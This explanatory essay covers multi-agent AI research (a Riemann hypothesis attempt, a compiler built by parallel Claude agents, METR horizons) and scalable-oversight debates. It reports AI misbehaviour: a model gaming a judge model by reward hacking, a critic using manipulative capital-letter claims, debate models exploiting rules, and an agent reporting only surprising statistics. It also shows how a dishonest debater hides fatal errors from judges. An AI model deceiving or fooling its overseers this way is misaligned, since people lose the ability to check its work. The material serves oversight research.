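Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies that each took on part of the work. Together they ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, compared their results with known zeros thousands of times, and refereed each other's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going", which seems to have helped Claude get over its initial doubts about making progress.

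The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, well beyond a single context window. At 40,000 tokens a day, one person would need about three working years to think through that much text. The subagents had a clear division of labour and an outside check, because a false claim about the zeros would often be inconsistent with the known zeros. No expert told them which idea to pursue.

They improved an existing kind of result but did not prove the hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view these approaches had no path to a proof. Raising the share of zeros in the right place to 100% would not have been enough, because that share can approach 100% while the number of exceptions grows without limit. For example, if about √*n* of the first *n* zeros were in the wrong place, there would be about 1,000 exceptions among the first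 million (0.1%) and about a million among the first trillion (0.0001%).

Comparing the August and November projects suggests that Alpöge's direction made a large difference, but the projects also differed in how long they lasted, and probably in the model and computing power they used. The August project also came before OpenAI's October result.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in everyday programming when it studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. The agents did more high-quality work for people who understood the subject better. Sumner's session shows, however, that a patient outsider can sometimes be enough.

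### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

In software projects, it is easier to see what passes between sessions, because the shared work is a set of files anyone can inspect. In *Building a C Compiler With a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

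No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code, and when one session ended, a new session started. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose different tasks. It then merged its changes with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. Agents also kept notes on progress and on what had failed.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down when they had to compile Linux, which the agents treated as one giant task. They all reached the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, a decades-old compiler, to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled,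 and different agents could look for different faults.

So a person found the way to split the work. The agents hadn't, although dividing a problem is the central skill in Christiano's scheme.

The finished compiler also had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. We would expect this if the state of the project had become too much for an agent to absorb in one session before changing it. The agents read about two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to one. This gives a rough sense of how much they had to read to add anything, though it overstates the reading needed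 to catch up on the project because they also read test results and other routine material.

Building a compiler also requires very little discovery. Textbooks explain how to do it, the C language has a written standard, and Claude had learned about both in training. The agents had no internet access during the project, so this knowledge had to come from the model's weights, and the notes only had to record the state of this particular program.

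### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. To find a model's horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and has the model attempt the same tasks. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and its horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

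The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after *t* months would be

27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours.

It would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in roughly 22 months. The formula only extends a trend. METR's title reflects how hard it has become to find tasks long enough to test the models.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works or how much it remembers. The model may finish far sooner, and it may use one context window or many.

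METR's measurement also leaves out the person's education, because the clock starts when someone who already has the relevant skills begins work. A programmer might take 27 hours to move a large program to a new database, because there are 200 places to change and each needs a test. The programmer learns a lot about that program but no new branch of computer science. Someone who had never programmed might need two years to reach the same point, and the measurement doesn't count those years. In Christiano's textbook problem, by contrast, nearly all the time is spent on education.

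The 27-hour horizon is still relevant to relays, because it is most of the working week that Zhu gave each of his 100,000 scientists. On tasks like METR's, a single model can now often do as much as one of those scientists would in most of their turn. But Zhu's scientists also have to absorb everything their predecessors learned and pass on what they add, and self-contained tasks don't measure that.

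### Short contexts with a very long education

All these cases are confounded by the agents' training, which had covered most of what people have written about mathematics and programming. When Claude proposed a chain of √*X* theta lifts, it was drawing on decades of work by specialists that it had learned in training. So we can't infer from the project's success whether workers with short contexts could have built up that knowledge themselves.

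This hardly matters for some purposes. Anyone who wants to supervise AI systems in the near future will be using models with this training, and the cases show that these models can extend existing fields a long way. It matters more for fields that nobody has developed yet, where training helps less and the group must accumulate the concepts itself.

Removing the confound would require a field that is absent from the training data, so that the agents have to learn it during the run. Researchers could invent one, such as a physics with different laws and its own mathematics, and write several million tokens of notes, experiments and proofs about it. Each agent would see at most a small part of this material, and nobody would train the model on it. The group would then have to answer questions that combine distant parts of the field, find the faulty step in a derivation, and prove something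 the material leaves open.

The scores would mean little without two comparisons. The same model with no material shows how much it can guess from fields it already knows. A model that sees all the material in one long window, or has trained on it, shows what is possible without the hand-offs. The share of the learning that survives the short contexts is then

(group's score − score with no material)/(score with all the material − score with no material).

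If the three scores were 40%, 5% and 75%, the group would have recovered half of what there was to learn. Repeating the test with shorter windows would show how short they can get before the group can no longer build on its own notes, a threshold Zhu and Christiano could only guess.

Existing tests contain parts of this design. The cartridge for the Kalamang textbook is one of the closest because Kalamang was nearly absent from the training data, but it stored the lessons in a trained memory rather than in notes.

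*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from material that training didn't cover, such as an invented legal system or an unfamiliar programming language. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the material, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of a sample of the tasks, which confirms that it could not rely on its training. With the material, it solved 23.7%, the best result among the ten models in the study. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is out of date, but comparing results with and without the material is still the right test. Each set of material fits in a single context window, so the benchmark measures learning from a text but not hand-offs between context windows.

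ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, so an agent can't pass by recalling a manual. At launch, the leading models scored below 1% on games that people could solve. The rules of each game take a person only minutes to learn, though, so they amount to much less knowledge than a research field contains.

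Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a historical version of the test: train a model only on text from before about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. That would test discovery more directly than an invented world, since the answer is known and nobody designed the path to it. But tensor calculus was already in print by then, so the model would start with the mathematics that Einstein had to learn from Grossmann. There is also far less text from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

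## Whether anyone can check understanding that no single reasoner holds

If a group learned an invented physics from scattered notes, that would show that the group can build understanding, but not how it would use that understanding. Christiano hoped to get powerful AI systems that do what people want by building them as groups whose members are all trying to help. But if a group understands something that none of its members does, their good intentions may have no influence on how the group uses that understanding.

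### Good people inside a machine they don't understand

The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person inside follows the rules and passes back sensible answers without understanding any Chinese. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

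In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky used the story in the opposite way. He assumed that the room as a whole does understand Chinese, and pointed out that the person inside has no influence over what it says. If someone asks the room what it wants for dinner, it may order fish. If the person inside hates fish, they can't change the order, because they don't know which characters mean fish.

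Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a group of people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that people's good intentions apply only to things they understand. In his view, giving the people in the group permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the group was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil.

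Zhu made a similar argument in five steps, using his example of uploading a human mind.

1. However the group divides the problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist.
2. That reasoning has to accumulate new knowledge and draw new conclusions from it.
3. The reasoning would take place in a mind made out of the workers, who would act as its "human transistors".
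4. Nobody knows how to make such a mind safe, and parts of it might pursue goals of their own.
5. So either the workers recognise the danger and leave the problem unsolved, or they go ahead and risk a catastrophe.

Zhu limited the third step to workers with about ten minutes each, because workers with a week could probably absorb a digest and do the important reasoning in their own heads. A language model with a window of a million tokens can hold about as much text as a person reads in 25 days, so it may also be able to do that reasoning itself, if the group can write a good digest.

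### Where Christiano expected the danger to come from

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he thought a system works against people only if something inside it is optimizing for the wrong thing. For example, if a group generates a million plans and keeps the one its members like most, it may end up with a plan that is unusually good at winning approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat.

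One commenter objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, since even human employees pursue their own interests. Christiano replied that he had described a goal and not claimed to have reached it. He too was worried about several sources of pressure, including ideas that spread through the group because they are good at spreading.

A group might also adopt a theory because it predicts well, even though nobody can explain why it works. The theory could be a harmless table of numbers for forecasting the weather, or a program that models its users and plans to mislead them. Christiano argued that such a program has to think about how to subvert the system. As long as the group can divide up the task of understanding those thoughts, it can find them by inspecting the theory.

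That condition assumes much of what Yudkowsky and Zhu dispute. If a group can't understand Hessian-free optimization in pieces, it is hard to see why it could understand a hostile plan that way. But the group only has to recognise a harmful plan, which may be easier than inventing the theory that contains it. Christiano expected each check to require only searches easier than the one being checked, which would keep the argument from being circular.

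Vaniver thought this only moved the problem. If the members do their jobs faithfully, their intentions hardly matter, and the outcome depends on the method for combining their work. He thought choosing a safe method looked as hard as the original problem.

### Messages short enough to vet

Even well-meaning members are a risk if a misleading argument can turn one of them against the group. Saunders's "high-bandwidth" overseer, who can read for up to a day, is exposed to such arguments. A "low-bandwidth" overseer sees only messages from a restricted set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages would be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would be unsafe.

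With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word messages and 10²⁸ possible seven-word messages, a hundredth of 10³⁰. Saunders's range for ordinary text was longer, at 10 to 38 words, because most random strings of words aren't English. A thousand people, each checking one message per second, would need about 28 hours to vet 10⁸ messages and about 3 × 10¹⁹ years to vet 10³⁰.

Short messages make an attack harder, but they also make concepts harder to convey. Ten words are enough to ask whether a tensor is zero, but not to explain what a tensor is. The message has to use pointers to the explanation instead, and a worker who opens one small piece at a time may never see enough to notice that the work is leading to harm. A high-bandwidth overseer can apply common sense to a summary of the whole plan, but a summary that long also has room for a manipulative argument.

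Christiano was encouraged by a game in which two people disagree about what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defend that claim with simpler claims about lines that meet at an angle. If they still disagree, the judge can look at a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily.

### One step of a film review at a time

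In 2020, Ought tested this kind of judging with people, using film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step. A claim passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covered 24 true claims, 25 false ones and 2,722 judgments.

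| What the judges evaluated | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (only two passed) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate accuracy because the researchers chose the cut-offs for passing a claim after seeing the data. With a different cut-off, the accuracy of the step-by-step method fell to 55%, little better than guessing. The results also don't show whether two layers of argument are better than one.

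Some mistakes happened because the evidence didn't fit into a step. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations from Ebert's review in which he called the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but they were hard to condense into a short quotation. In other cases, the subclaims sounded relevant but left a gap in the argument, and the second expert couldn't point out the gap by quoting the review.

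Judges who compared a claim with its subclaims could see up to 600 characters, or about 100 words. That limit is well above the 38 words that Christiano thought probably unsafe, but it was often too short to convey the meaning of a one-page review. The experts had read the whole review, so the experiment tested whether judges can check something that one person understands. Checking a theory that nobody understands as a whole is likely to be harder.

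### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Christiano later helped show that checking an argument in pieces can fail even when people can understand every piece. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates about physics problems with judges who knew less than the debaters. Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

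A simple version uses logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts that

- A is true, and
- if A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so if F is false, either A or the "if" statement must be false. The honest debater knows that F is false but doesn't know which statement to attack. The dishonest debater can split both statements again in the same way, and after 20 rounds there are 2²⁰ statements, or about a million. Exactly one is false, so a judge who checks 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

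Deciding which half to attack can be extremely hard. In an example adapted from Barnes and Christiano, a debater falsely claims that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is prime. The debater says it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the two statements is wrong. But anyone who could always tell which statement was wrong could keep halving the range and find a factor after about 1,000 questions.

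Some honest arguments look the same to a judge as flawed ones: they are long, every step the judge checks is sound, and the opponent insists there is an error somewhere. In one set of honest physics arguments, the debaters already had about 30 claims after expanding less than half of each tree. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

HCH has the same weakness, because a worker may split a question into others that nobody in the tree can answer reliably. People may be unable to tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one without unpacking the whole tree. This weakens Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, because to find a hostile plan inside a theory, the group has to know where to look as well as understand each piece.

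### Ruling out delicate arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which hiding an error no longer helps a debater win. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then find a subclaim for which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins.

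But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. The guarantee for honest arguments therefore covers only those that don't depend on very small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit because the method, when it errs, tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. They also corrected their definition of this condition because an error in an earlier version affected the main theorem.

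*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. Bob can dispute one of Alice's subclaims, or win by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Suppose they agree to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do when fewer than 50 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of these at random. If she says that only 50 do, she may be wrong about just one, so Bob can reject the argument as too delicate.

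If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, he would need about 1,000 attempts on average to expose a false claim in an argument five levels deep. Such an argument could have 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about how people judge.

Models trained to debate don't always behave as the theorems require. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the 2025 version of the rules, and the models learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses or stopped producing useful arguments. These models had only a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

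Google DeepMind got better results from a simpler debate about competition mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a model trained on a judge model's scores, with no critic, learned to fool the judge. The scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between this method's best accuracy and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. But the critic also used misleading tactics, such as writing in capital letters and announcing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses. The judge also saw the whole debate, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that see only one step.

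Human judges have weaknesses too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is delicate because one false step can ruin it, so debate rules that reject delicate arguments could reject a long, correct proof. But if the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check all million steps instead of a sample of 1,000. This is how mathematicians could accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, even though nobody had read it all.

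Formal proof also resolves part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a reliable checker rejects false steps whatever the writer's intentions. A hostile worker can still waste the group's time.

People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose a programmer uses natural numbers for bank balances and proves that no balance ever falls below zero. The proof is correct, but it would also hold for a bank that lets customers withdraw more than they have.

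Definitions are less of an obstacle to checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, in terms mathematicians agreed on long ago. A group that develops a new field has to write its own definitions, and judging whether they capture the right ideas is a large part of understanding the field.

A statement can also be correct but leave out something important. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also secretly makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Testing it on cubes wouldn't reveal the signals, and neither would a proof that it always solves them. Christiano proposed having a smarter overseer examine the reasoning of the AI that wrote the program. He hoped to get that overseer through amplification, so his proposal also depends on whether a group can understand complicated reasoning in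 pieces.

Many important questions have no formal statement. A proof checker can confirm that an orbit follows from Einstein's equations, but not that planets move that way or that a textbook explains it clearly. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent on a social-science project, which could calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups of people and then write only about the most surprising one. The paper would mislead its readers even if a computer had verified every calculation.
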